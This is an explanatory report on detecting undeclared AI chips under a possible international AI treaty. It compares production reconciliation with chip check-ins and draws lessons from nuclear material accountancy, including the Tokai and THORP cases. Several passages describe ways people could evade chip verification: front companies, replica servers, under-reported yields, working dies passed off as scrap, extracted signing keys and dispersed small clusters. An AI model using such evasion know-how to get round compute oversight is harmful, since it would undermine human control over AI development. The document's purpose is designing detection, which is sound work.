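# Finding undeclared AI chips: production reconciliation compared with chip check-ins

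## What is an undeclared AI chip, and what would reveal it?

An AI chip is a data-centre processor specialised for training or running AI models. Training the most capable models takes thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months, and only a few companies can make them. An international limit on AI development would therefore depend heavily on a verifier keeping count of chips. The verifier might be an international agency or the inspectors of a rival state. An undeclared chip is an AI chip that its holder keeps or uses without the verifier learning of it from official reports.

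No agreement of this kind is in force. The closest existing system is US export controls, which have restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, but smugglers still get some chips through. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

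A verifier could notice a missing chip in two main ways. Production reconciliation compares the chips that factories made and shipped with the chips that inspectors find at sites, in repair or destroyed. If inspectors find fewer, the rest are somewhere else. In a check-in system, each chip sends a signed message, called an attestation, to the verifier's server on a schedule, and the verifier investigates when a chip stops sending messages or sends one from the wrong place.

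### The life of a chip

Every AI chip starts as a pattern on a silicon wafer in a fabrication plant, or fab. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that only two or three plants run the process used to make most AI chips. Two or three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the logic chip. Packaging plants join logic and memory into a module, testers check it, and a server builder installs it in a server, often with seven others.

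*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes ways a state could produce undeclared chips at this stage. A fab could under-report the output of its declared machines or install undeclared ones. The state could also build a secret fab, which looks hardest because one company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used for leading-edge chips.

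Huawei, the Chinese technology company, allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. TSMC's output figures could still have been accurate, because the false entry would have been the customer's name. A verifier might have discovered this only by going to the customer's stated address and asking to see the chips.

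A chip may change hands several times between the factory and the data centre. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia sells some chips directly to end customers and some through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro. Others go through a few large distributors, which usually pass them to a scattered network of small resellers. AI chips are easy to carry and factories make millions a year (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025), so each handover is a chance to divert some. During this period the verifier must rely mostly on records such as waybills, warehouse receipts and inventory logs. A chip in a crate has no power or network connection and cannot check in, so check-ins would not reveal a theft in transit until the chip was due to report from its destination.

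Someone could remove declared chips from a data centre and leave fakes in their place. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment in which prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China, and that the scheme left non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers for inspectors to see. A declared data centre can also hold undeclared chips, either mixed in with the listed ones or kept in a room that supposedly contains none.

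Chips also break. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, found that technicians physically replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. A chip removed from a server may go to a repair shop, a second owner or a scrap merchant, so a chip recorded as broken may still be working in someone else's server. Scher and colleagues would have the verifier count every broken or surplus chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction. Baker suggests making owners store old chips until they are obsolete, as an alternative to watching their destruction.

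Baker argues that a list like this can be complete because a chip at an undeclared location either came from secret production or moved there from a declared location, so a verifier who watches both routes covers every possibility. The argument works only for chips made after the watching begins. Legacy chips, which predate the rules, may already be at undeclared locations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that millions of AI chips already existed and that, to their knowledge, nobody had tracked them centrally.

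### Two regimes

Scher and Thiergart divide methods for locating AI chips into low-tech and high-tech approaches. The low-tech approach relies on inspections and a chip registry, which records each chip's identifier, owner and location. Countries report which data centres hold AI chips, inspectors visit to check that a random sample of the listed chips is there, and cameras may monitor the sites between visits. The high-tech approach relies on mechanisms in or beside the chip that provide evidence of its location, for example by responding to a trusted server so quickly that the chip cannot be far away.

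The inspection approach suits *consolidation*, a rule that AI chips above a small number must stay in declared, monitored sites. Keeping them anywhere else breaks the rule, so an inspector who finds forty H100s in an undeclared warehouse does not need to know what they were computing or whether anyone had switched them on.

Under dispersed control, the same forty chips might be legal, because a chip violates the rules only if it stops reporting or reports from a forbidden place. Owners would prefer this, since they wouldn't have to let foreign inspectors into their buildings and the verifier might learn only each chip's general location. But the evidence is weaker. A message can be missing for many reasons, and one that arrives proves little if someone has extracted the chip's private key, the secret number it uses to sign messages, and put it in another machine.

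Scher and colleagues chose consolidation mainly because they do not trust today's chips, and they expect secure on-chip mechanisms to need another two to five years of development. A more basic problem, they add, is that an owner who wants to stay hidden can decline to install the firmware update that would make the chip report.

Both regimes track the chips themselves. A verifier could instead search for secret data centres, but Scher and Thiergart advise against depending on that. Once a verifier loses track of an AI chip, it is hard to tell from other computer equipment at a distance and has no significant physical signature. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, a small fraction of which hold AI chips, and advances in distributed training are making it easier for several buildings to do the work of one.

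### The sixteen-chip rule

MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, is the most detailed version of consolidation. It would require any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (16 "H100-equivalents") to be in a facility that the state has declared to the treaty's technical body. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would therefore be exactly at the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it.

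States would have 120 days to find and gather all such clusters and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. States would update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval. Owners would keep their property. Large data centres could stay where they are under monitoring, while smaller clusters might have to move to a shared facility, where their owners could use them remotely.

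The figure of 16 is based partly on how long training would take. The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation) and requires monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 working in a fast low-precision format at half its peak rate performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At that rate, 16 H100s would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the ban threshold in about two years. A cheat with a legal number of chips could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold unnoticed, but a banned run would take impractically long.

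The figure also has to be high enough not to affect ordinary people. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university lab. A lower figure would be harder to enforce, because smaller clusters are harder to find. The table gives the draft's training times and its assessment of how hard clusters of each size are to find. The power column is the number of chips multiplied by the 700 watts that one H100 draws, and excludes cooling and everything else in the building.

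| H100-equivalents | Power for the chips alone | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | How hard to find, per Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Likely easy |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kW | 28 hours | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size |
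| 16 | 11 kW | 7 days | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |

A site with 100,000 chips can be found from satellite images, its heat and its transmission lines, and often from newspaper reports. Sixteen chips draw about as much power as sixteen American homes. The ratings in the last column are judgements, and Scher's earlier paper with Thiergart was more pessimistic about mid-sized sites. Scher and Thiergart thought that searching for data centres might work if the ones that mattered held more than 50,000 chips, but even then would be less robust than tracking chips. Either way, the rule's threshold is well within the range where satellites are no help, so enforcement there depends on sales records, informants and the chip count itself.

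### How many missing chips matter

To estimate the cost of inspections, Baker assumed that a serious violation would take between 10,000 and 100,000 AI chips running for a year. At the speed assumed in the table, that is between 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, or several hundred to several thousand times the threshold for MIRI's ban. Baker was thinking of industrial-scale training, whereas MIRI wants to stop anything close to the state of the art of 2025. MIRI also adds a margin because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year.

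The smallest violation of MIRI's rule would be much harder to find than the smallest violation Baker considers. The research group Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled AI computing power is equivalent to 660,000 chips, roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a stock of about 22 million. Baker's smallest violation would be about one chip in 2,200 of that stock, while MIRI's, at 17 chips, would be fewer than one in a million.

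Suppose that inspections have a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing any particular missing chip, independently of the others. They would almost certainly detect a diversion of 10,000 chips, but would have less than a 2 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of 17. This is why *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) can propose random audits instead of a complete check. A frontier training run needs so many chips that a partial check would probably find evidence.

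Scher and colleagues insist that the danger of hidden chips depends on their absolute number, and even a record that is 99 per cent complete could miss 220,000 chips in a stock of 22 million. Routine repairs also make the record harder to interpret. If the supercomputing centre's replacement rate held everywhere, about 100,000 chips a year would come out of their servers for innocent reasons, as many as in Baker's largest violation. That rate comes from one fleet of a thousand chips, though, so it may not be typical.

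Small clusters can also add up. A network of 625 sites with 16 chips each would contain 10,000 chips, and no single site would look illegal. After modelling this kind of distributed training, MIRI extended its rule to clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that this extension would nearly double an evader's costs.

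### Detection probability, detection time and false alarms

*Detection probability* is the chance that a diversion of a given size causes an alarm within a given period. Diversion means removing a chip from its reported place or owner without telling the verifier. A detection probability of 90 per cent is meaningless unless the size and period are specified. Baker's 90 per cent is the chance of detecting the large violation described above within a year.

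*Detection time* is the time between a diversion and the alarm it causes. It needs to be shorter when more chips are diverted. At the table's speeds, about 130 H100s can reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 90 days, the longest interval that MIRI's draft allows between updates of the register. A larger hidden cluster that starts work straight away could finish a banned training run before the next update is due. However, the thief needs time to ship, install and connect the chips, which gives the verifier longer to detect the diversion.

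A *false alarm* is an alarm when nobody has diverted a chip. A stocktaker may misread a serial number, or a network outage may cause a chip to miss its check-in. Verifiers can usually reduce false alarms by tolerating a small discrepancy in the count or by allowing more time after a missed check-in before they treat the chip as missing. The drawback is that they detect diversions later or never notice small ones.

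When violations are rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. If thieves have diverted 100 of 100,000 chips, a test that flags 90 per cent of diverted chips and 1 per cent of the others raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about eleven alarms in twelve implicate an honest owner. In general, if thieves have diverted a fraction *p* of chips, and the test flags a fraction *d* of those and a fraction *f* of the rest, the share of alarms that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

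The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on *p*, the rate of diversion. With Epoch AI's figure of 3 per cent instead of one in a thousand, the same test gives 2,700 correct alarms and 970 false ones, so nearly three in four are real. A detector would therefore look fairly trustworthy at today's rate of smuggling. An agreement that worked would lower that rate, and inspectors using the same detector would then spend most of their time on broken cables and clerical errors. They can reduce this problem somewhat by looking at how alarms cluster, since ninety missing chips from one owner in one week are much harder to attribute to chance than ninety scattered across the world.

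## How does nuclear material accountancy detect missing material, and how well has it worked?

Nuclear inspectors have had to weigh missed thefts against false alarms for more than sixty years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states are turning civilian nuclear material into weapons, carried out its first inspection in 1962. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept these checks, called "safeguards", on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. Much of the inspectors' work is calculating from a plant's records how much material it should hold and comparing that with how much is there. Production reconciliation would apply the same method to chips.

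### The balance equation

A plant's operator divides it into *material balance areas*, zones in which staff can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. Staff take stock at intervals and then calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF). In the terms that the IAEA (2022) uses in its *Safeguards Glossary*, the equation is:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

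The first three terms give the book inventory, the amount that should be there. Receipts include any other increase, such as plutonium formed in a reactor, and shipments include any other decrease, such as measured waste and radioactive decay. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left, so if the stocktakers find 590 kg, MUF is 10 kg. Theft or slightly inaccurate scales could explain the difference.

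Even when nobody has taken any material, the difference between a plant's records and its measured inventory is rarely zero, because plutonium in a tank has to be measured rather than counted. A reprocessing plant, which recovers plutonium and uranium from spent reactor fuel, dissolves the fuel in acid and moves the solution through tanks and pipes. Staff weigh a tank, take a sample and measure its concentration, and each step adds a small error. The errors can go either way, so a plant sometimes appears to have gained plutonium.

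Some material also sticks to the equipment. Japanese officials admitted in May 1994 that 154 pounds (70 kg) of missing plutonium had collected as dust in 17 glove boxes on a fuel production line at Tokai, according to a campaign newsletter, Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). In February 2005 the UK Atomic Energy Authority said that nearly 66 pounds (30 kg) of plutonium was unaccounted for at Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England. The authority said this was within international standards and that there was no evidence of a real loss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can’t Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*.

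Clerical mistakes are a separate problem because the usual estimates of measurement error leave them out. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) recently checked the source documents behind Sellafield's declared MUF. Its report, *Sellafield inspection ID 53950* (2026), records two minor shortfalls, one in quality-control checks and one in how the company assessed inventory differences.

### How large a loss raises the alarm

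The operator combines the measurement errors in all four terms to estimate σ, the standard deviation of MUF. If nobody has taken anything and the errors follow a normal distribution, MUF varies around zero with standard deviation σ.

Suppose the operator will tolerate false alarms in 5 per cent of honest balances. In a normal distribution, 5 per cent of results lie more than 1.645σ above the average, so the alarm should go off when MUF exceeds 1.645σ. Now suppose a thief has taken an amount *L*. MUF then varies around *L* instead of zero. For 95 per cent of results to exceed the threshold, *L* must be another 1.645σ above it:

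*L* = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

This is the smallest loss that the test detects reliably. A smaller loss may still raise the alarm, and a loss of exactly 1.645σ has an even chance of doing so. The IAEA generally prefers a lower false-alarm probability, such as 1 per cent, which raises the threshold to 2.33σ and the smallest reliably detected loss to about 4σ.

The amount in kilograms depends on the plant. The IAEA expects an uncertainty in the material balance of 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 per cent for plutonium fuel fabrication and 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing. These values come from operating experience in the 1970s, so a modern plant may do better.

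The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield is an example of a large plant. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006), a paper from the companies that ran it, reports that it processed more than 5,700 tonnes of spent fuel in about ten years, or roughly 570 tonnes a year. Liquid that later leaked from the plant contained 160 kg of plutonium and 22 tonnes of uranium, according to *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, Engineering X's case study of the accident. If that ratio was typical, about 4.1 tonnes of plutonium passed through THORP each year. One per cent of this is 41 kg, so an annual balance would reliably detect only losses above about 136 kg.

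The IAEA measures losses against the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In the example, a thief could take about 17 significant quantities of plutonium a year before the balance reliably detected the theft. A theft of 8 kg would set off the 5 per cent test about 7 per cent of the time, hardly more often than if nothing had been stolen. To detect 8 kg reliably, the plant would have to cut its uncertainty to about 0.06 per cent.

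A thief can leave the missing plutonium visible in the accounts, without forging any records, and hope that inspectors put it down to measurement error. The IAEA calls this method "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for).

### How soon the alarm has to come

The IAEA also considers how quickly a state could make use of stolen material. It estimates a *conversion time* for each form, meaning the time needed to turn the material into metal bomb components:

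| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds, such as plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months |

These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything it needs, and they exclude the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The IAEA uses them to decide how quickly it must be able to detect a theft. Its inspection goal for a plant has two parts. The quantity part is to establish that nobody has diverted a significant quantity between stocktakes, and the timeliness part is to check periodically that nobody has removed that much abruptly.

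Full stocktakes are too infrequent to detect missing material in time. THORP had to shut down for each one, which Burrows and colleagues say happened at least every six months. A state that stole plutonium oxide just after one stocktake could have finished converting it months before the next.

One answer is *near-real-time accountancy*. The operator keeps detailed records of every item that contains nuclear material, estimates how much is inside the running equipment, and sends the data to the IAEA almost immediately. Inspectors can then calculate a balance far more often without stopping the plant. The table applies this to the THORP example, assuming that the uncertainty stays at 1 per cent of the plutonium processed since the last balance and that errors in successive balances are independent.

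| Time between balances | Plutonium processed | σ | Loss detected 95% of the time | Significant quantities | Chance of at least one false alarm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4,100 kg | 41 kg | 136 kg | 17 | 5% |
| 6 months | 2,070 kg | 21 kg | 68 kg | 8.5 | 10% |
| 1 month | 345 kg | 3.5 kg | 11 kg | 1.4 | 46% |

Monthly balances come close to detecting the loss of a single significant quantity, but testing twelve times a year makes a false alarm more likely. To bring the annual chance of one back to 5 per cent, inspectors would have to raise the threshold, which would increase the smallest reliably detected loss from 11 kg to about 15 kg. The table's figures for short intervals are also optimistic, because calculating the balance more often doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how much material is in the pipes.

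Frequent balances work best against a sudden theft. If a thief took 1 kg a month instead, each month's loss would be less than a third of σ. Inspectors can look for this by adding up the MUF from successive periods, since random errors partly cancel while the losses accumulate. But systematic errors accumulate too. If a scale always reads half a per cent high, more weighings won't cancel the error.

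### Items, seals and cameras

Accounting is much easier when material comes in separate, identifiable units, such as fuel assemblies or numbered drums. The IAEA calls this *item form*. It uses *bulk form* for liquids, gases, powders and large numbers of small pellets that nobody identifies individually. In an area that handles only items, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero, and any other result is a reason to investigate. AI chips would count as items because they have serial numbers.

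Inspectors don't usually check every item. Suppose a store has 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief would have to empty four of them to get a significant quantity. The IAEA's formula for the number of cans to check is

*n* = *N*(1 − β<sup>1/*D*</sup>)

where *N* is the number of cans, *D* is the number the thief must empty and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. For a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one emptied can, inspectors would need to check 438. For a 50 per cent chance they would need 160, and for 20 per cent only 55.

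The formula assumes that an inspector who examines an emptied can will notice the material is missing. But a thief might fill the can with something else, or borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection. The thief could also take 8 grams from each of the thousand cans instead of emptying four. Every can would then be only 0.4 per cent short, which a quick check would miss. To detect this, the inspectors again have to measure bulk material and send some samples to a laboratory.

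Seals and cameras reduce how often inspectors have to do this. A seal joins the moving parts of a container so that nobody can open it without leaving evidence. The simpler kind has unique markings that inspectors examine later. An electronic seal uses a battery-powered circuit to monitor a loop, such as a fibre-optic cable, and log every opening. Some electronic seals can report remotely, much as a chip would check in. Cameras record what happens between visits. As long as the seals stay intact and the cameras keep working, inspectors have what the IAEA calls *continuity of knowledge* and can rely on their last measurement.

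A broken seal doesn't prove theft, since someone may have broken it by accident or in an emergency. The IAEA settles such cases by measuring the material again. Where remeasuring would be difficult, it normally uses two containment or surveillance measures together, so that one failure doesn't force a new measurement.

### The shortfall at Tokai

On 28 January 2003 the Japanese government announced that a reprocessing plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it began operating in 1977. The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported that the science ministry denied any illicit removal. The plant had processed 1,003 tons of spent fuel and extracted 6.9 tons of plutonium, so the shortfall was nearly 3 per cent of the expected amount, or almost 26 significant quantities.

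The IAEA had known of a problem for years. It had inspected the plant since 1977, but it did not agree with Japan to take random samples from the tanks of highly radioactive liquid waste until 1996. In 1998 it told the Japanese authorities that its measurements differed from the operator's. While the plant was shut between 1997 and 2000, the IAEA, the Japanese authorities and the operator worked on better ways to measure how much plutonium went into the waste. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reported that the agency said it was still confident that nobody had diverted any material.

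On 1 April 2003 the ministry published a breakdown. It had traced 106 kg to the liquid waste, some of which the plant had since turned into glass. Another 29 kg had undergone radioactive decay, and 12 kg had probably stuck to pieces of fuel tube that went into a separate waste stream. The ministry attributed the remaining 59 kg to the difficulty of calculating how much plutonium forms in reactor fuel. According to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), the ministry said the IAEA had endorsed its findings.

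The explanation for the waste is fairly convincing, because the IAEA had taken its own samples. The last 59 kg is harder to judge. It was about 0.8 per cent of the plutonium expected, which is well within the error that the IAEA considers normal for reprocessing, and over 26 years it averages little more than 2 kg a year. But it is also more than seven significant quantities. Inspectors can't tell from the accounts alone whether a plant's estimate was slightly wrong or somebody slowly stole plutonium, so the IAEA's confidence had to rest partly on other evidence.

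### The leak at THORP

At THORP, plutonium really did go missing, through a leak rather than theft. When spent fuel arrived, the operator calculated its uranium and plutonium content from reactor records. After dissolving the fuel, staff measured the content in two accountancy tanks. The difference between the calculated and measured figures is called the *shipper/receiver difference*. In mid-2004, a pipe feeding one of the tanks began to leak onto the floor of a sealed, heavily shielded cell, so less material reached the tank than had left the previous stage.

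An early sign appeared in the accounts in July and August 2004, when the difference went slightly outside its normal range. Safeguards staff were not concerned, according to a US Department of Energy review of the accident. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems gives the difference as 0.59 per cent, against a normal margin of plus or minus 0.45 per cent. If that margin was meant to cover 95 per cent of results when no material was missing, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in a hundred batches, which was rare enough to justify a second look but hardly a shutdown.

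In January 2005 the pipe broke completely and the leak grew. By March the difference had reached 3 per cent. Staff first suspected an error in the calculations, but by late March rechecks and new measurements had confirmed that the loss was real. They put a camera into the cell and found the leak on 20 April, at least eight months after it started. About 83,000 litres of liquid had collected on the floor, containing 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities. The cell's steel lining contained the liquid, and the operator had recovered all of it by June.

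Other instruments should have found the leak sooner. THORP's safety case had assumed that staff would detect and recover a leak within days, according to Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)*. The cell had a level detector, but it had been giving falsely low readings for months and nobody had hurried to repair it. Three samples from the cell floor contained uranium and plutonium, but staff overlooked them among a lot of other data. Burrows and colleagues describe a "new plant" mindset, in which operators thought a leak so unlikely that they looked for other explanations. The leak went on for months even though the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom, had a continuous presence at the plant and their own instruments.

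Efforts to keep accurate accounts had helped cause the accident. The designers had hung the tanks from load cells so that staff could weigh them precisely. Engineers later removed the blocks that limited the tanks' movement because they worried about the effect on the cell walls in an earthquake. From 1996, operators stirred the tanks for longer, and when the tanks were only partly full, to see whether this would make the measurements more accurate. The tanks swung more than the designers had intended, and the pipe eventually failed from metal fatigue.

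Accountancy detected a loss that the plant's other safeguards had missed, but slowly, and only once the loss was several times larger than the normal error. A thief who removed plutonium at the rate of the early leak and stopped before January might never have prompted an investigation.

### The record

Baker writes that until the 1990s, the IAEA's system concentrated on the facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. These failures, the agency's most serious, had little to do with measurement error. Iraq, for example, came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections. In every case, the state abandoned its programme or others discovered it before it produced a weapon.

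Iraq's near success persuaded governments to strengthen the system. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the 1997 model Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with cloth and analyse particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across for signs of past nuclear work. But to find an undeclared site, they depend on their own limited information and on tips that national intelligence agencies choose to give them.

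Baker finds no known major failure of the stronger system, or of the strongest systems for verifying arms-limitation treaties and nuclear test bans. This is encouraging, but Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations, all of which the systems detected. If there were three independent attempts, even a system that missed 63 per cent of violations would have had a 5 per cent chance of catching all three. The record would also omit any diversion that nobody noticed.

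Later reporting from the IAEA is mostly consistent with Baker's finding. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency concluded for 2024 that the material it safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan had remained in peaceful activities. It reached a similar conclusion about the selected facilities it safeguards in the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

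Iran is the large exception. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, when Israel began a bombing campaign that the United States later joined. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* gives the agency's view that this would be enough for 10 nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. Using the significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235 gives a similar number, since 60 per cent of 440.9 kg is about 265 kg, or between 10 and 11 significant quantities.

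Inspectors have not returned to Iran's bombed nuclear sites. In February 2026 the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge over all previously declared material at the affected facilities (AFP, *UN nuclear watchdog calls on Iran to cooperate 'constructively'*, 2026). A new war began the next day, with further strikes on nuclear sites (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). By September the agency could not establish the size, composition or location of Iran's uranium stockpile (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026).

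Inspectors have also never seen one of Iran's declared enrichment plants. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing started. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

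None of this shows that Iran has diverted its uranium, and the IAEA believes that most of it is still intact. But the 440.9 kg figure is only a book inventory. Without a closing inventory to subtract from it, the agency can't calculate MUF, however good its instruments are. By mid-November 2026 it had been waiting seventeen months for one, far longer than the one to three weeks it estimates as the conversion time for highly enriched uranium compounds.

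## How would chips be reconciled from the factory to the declared site?

An AI chip begins as one of several dozen rectangles, called *dies*, on a silicon wafer. Nobody knows how many of the dies work until they are tested, so the early part of a chip ledger has some of the uncertainty of a nuclear reprocessing plant's accounts. Finished chips are individually numbered, so the later part should balance exactly.

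For all the chips made since the rules began, the verifier would calculate:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips in transit − chips in repair − chips destroyed

### The ledger

Each term comes from companies' own records, so the verifier needs an independent way to check it. The table follows a chip through seven stages, and the last column lists mistakes that would happen even if nobody cheated.

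| Stage | Company's record | Independent check | Likely honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | Fab's production log | Instruments on machines; purchases of blank wafers and chemicals | Broken wafers, trial wafers, wafers still in production at month end |
| Dies tested | Pass or fail result for each die | Retests of a random sample | A faulty tester that rejects good dies |
| Packages assembled | Log matching dies to packages | Deliveries of memory to the packaging plant | Packages that fail the final test |
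| Servers shipped | Packing list and waybill | Buyer's receipt; GPS on the vehicle | Late receipts, split consignments |
| Chips installed | Site's list of serial numbers | Random serial-number checks | Mistyped numbers, swapped boards |
| Chips in repair | Return form | Visits to the repair shop | A replacement logged without the original |
| Chips destroyed | Destruction certificate | Inspector or camera at the crusher | Unreadable numbers, boards counted by the boxful |

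Wafers are the easiest to count. Shavit (2023) argues in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for verifying rules on AI training, that monitoring production lines could give a reliable worldwide total fairly simply. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the technology needed for efficient training. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest a cruder check in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, working out a plant's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. That would expose an undeclared production hall, but it would miss a plant that ran at 90 per cent of capacity and declared 80 per cent, because both figures are below the maximum.

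An advanced wafer spends about three months in production, so dies finished in April come from wafers started around January. The verifier would have to match dies to starting wafers by wafer number, because comparing April's starts with April's output would produce a discrepancy whenever the fab sped up or slowed down.

The ledger also has to record what is on each wafer. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, Chinese buyers could obtain restricted chips by giving the fab a false export classification. A wafer of AI chips misdescribed by the customer would never enter the ledger. Inspectors could guard against this by examining samples partway through production. Wasil and colleagues suggest such sampling to check that chips contain any security features the agreement requires.

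### What an uncertain yield can hide

Suppose a fab completes 10,000 wafers in a month, each with 60 candidate dies, a realistic number for a die as large as the H100's. That makes 600,000 candidates, and the *yield* is the fraction that work. If the fab reports a yield of 70 per cent, it should have 420,000 good dies and 180,000 rejects. If the true yield was 71 per cent, another 6,000 dies worked, and the fab could sell them secretly without contradicting its wafer count.

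Yields can easily move by a percentage point for innocent reasons, such as a contaminated batch or a design change, so a verifier who knew only the number of wafers would have no grounds to object. Yet diverting 6,000 H100s a month would supply enough chips in the first month to fill 375 clusters of the largest size that MIRI's draft treaty allows to go undeclared. After two months, the total would be 12,000 chips, more than the smallest violation that Baker considered serious. If one percentage point is the standard deviation of the verifier's estimate, the test used for nuclear material would reliably detect only losses of about 20,000 dies a month or more.

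Inspectors could estimate the yield themselves by retesting randomly chosen dies. For a true yield *y* and a sample of *n* dies, the standard error of the estimate is roughly √(*y*(1 − *y*)/*n*). With a yield of 70 per cent, retesting 2,100 dies gives a standard error of one percentage point, or 6,000 dies. To reduce the standard error to 600 dies, inspectors would have to retest about 156,000, a quarter of the month's output. Even that figure is optimistic, because defects tend to cluster on particular wafers.

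### Counting the dies one by one

Fabs already collect most of the data needed for a proper count. Before a wafer is cut, a machine probes each die, tests it electrically and logs the result. Each entry can identify the die by its wafer number, row and column. The month's ledger would then have 600,000 numbered lines, and each line would have to show where its die went: into a package with a known serial number, into a particular storage box or into the crusher. Any die without a recorded destination would count as missing, whether or not the fab had recorded it as working, so the balance would no longer depend on the yield.

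The number must stay with the die after it leaves the wafer. Shavit notes that manufacturers often burn into the chip a serial number that inspectors can read electronically or on the chip itself. If the manufacturer linked that number to the die's position on the wafer, an inspector in a data centre could trace a chip back to the hour of its first test.

However, the fab still produces the pass or fail results itself, so a dishonest manager could record 6,000 working dies as failures and send them out as scrap. Even dies that really fail may be useful, because a die with a few faulty sections can often run with those sections switched off, and manufacturers routinely sell such chips. Rejected dies therefore need the same supervision as good ones until someone has verifiably destroyed them.

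Inspectors would only have to test a random sample of the rejects before they were crushed. If 6,000 of the 180,000 rejects worked, or one in 30, testing 68 would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one working die. If only 600 worked, inspectors would have to test about 690 for the same chance. This takes much less testing than estimating the yield, because working dies should hardly ever be among the rejects. A single working reject could be the result of a dirty probe, so finding one would justify testing a larger sample before any accusation.

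The manager could best evade this check by keeping the working dies and filling the scrap box with pieces of some other product. To catch the swap, inspectors would have to read the numbers on a sample of the rejects. Many rejects won't switch on, so each die would need a mark that someone could read under a microscope. Fabs may also resist because they guard their yields closely, and anyone who counted the crushed dies could calculate the yield.

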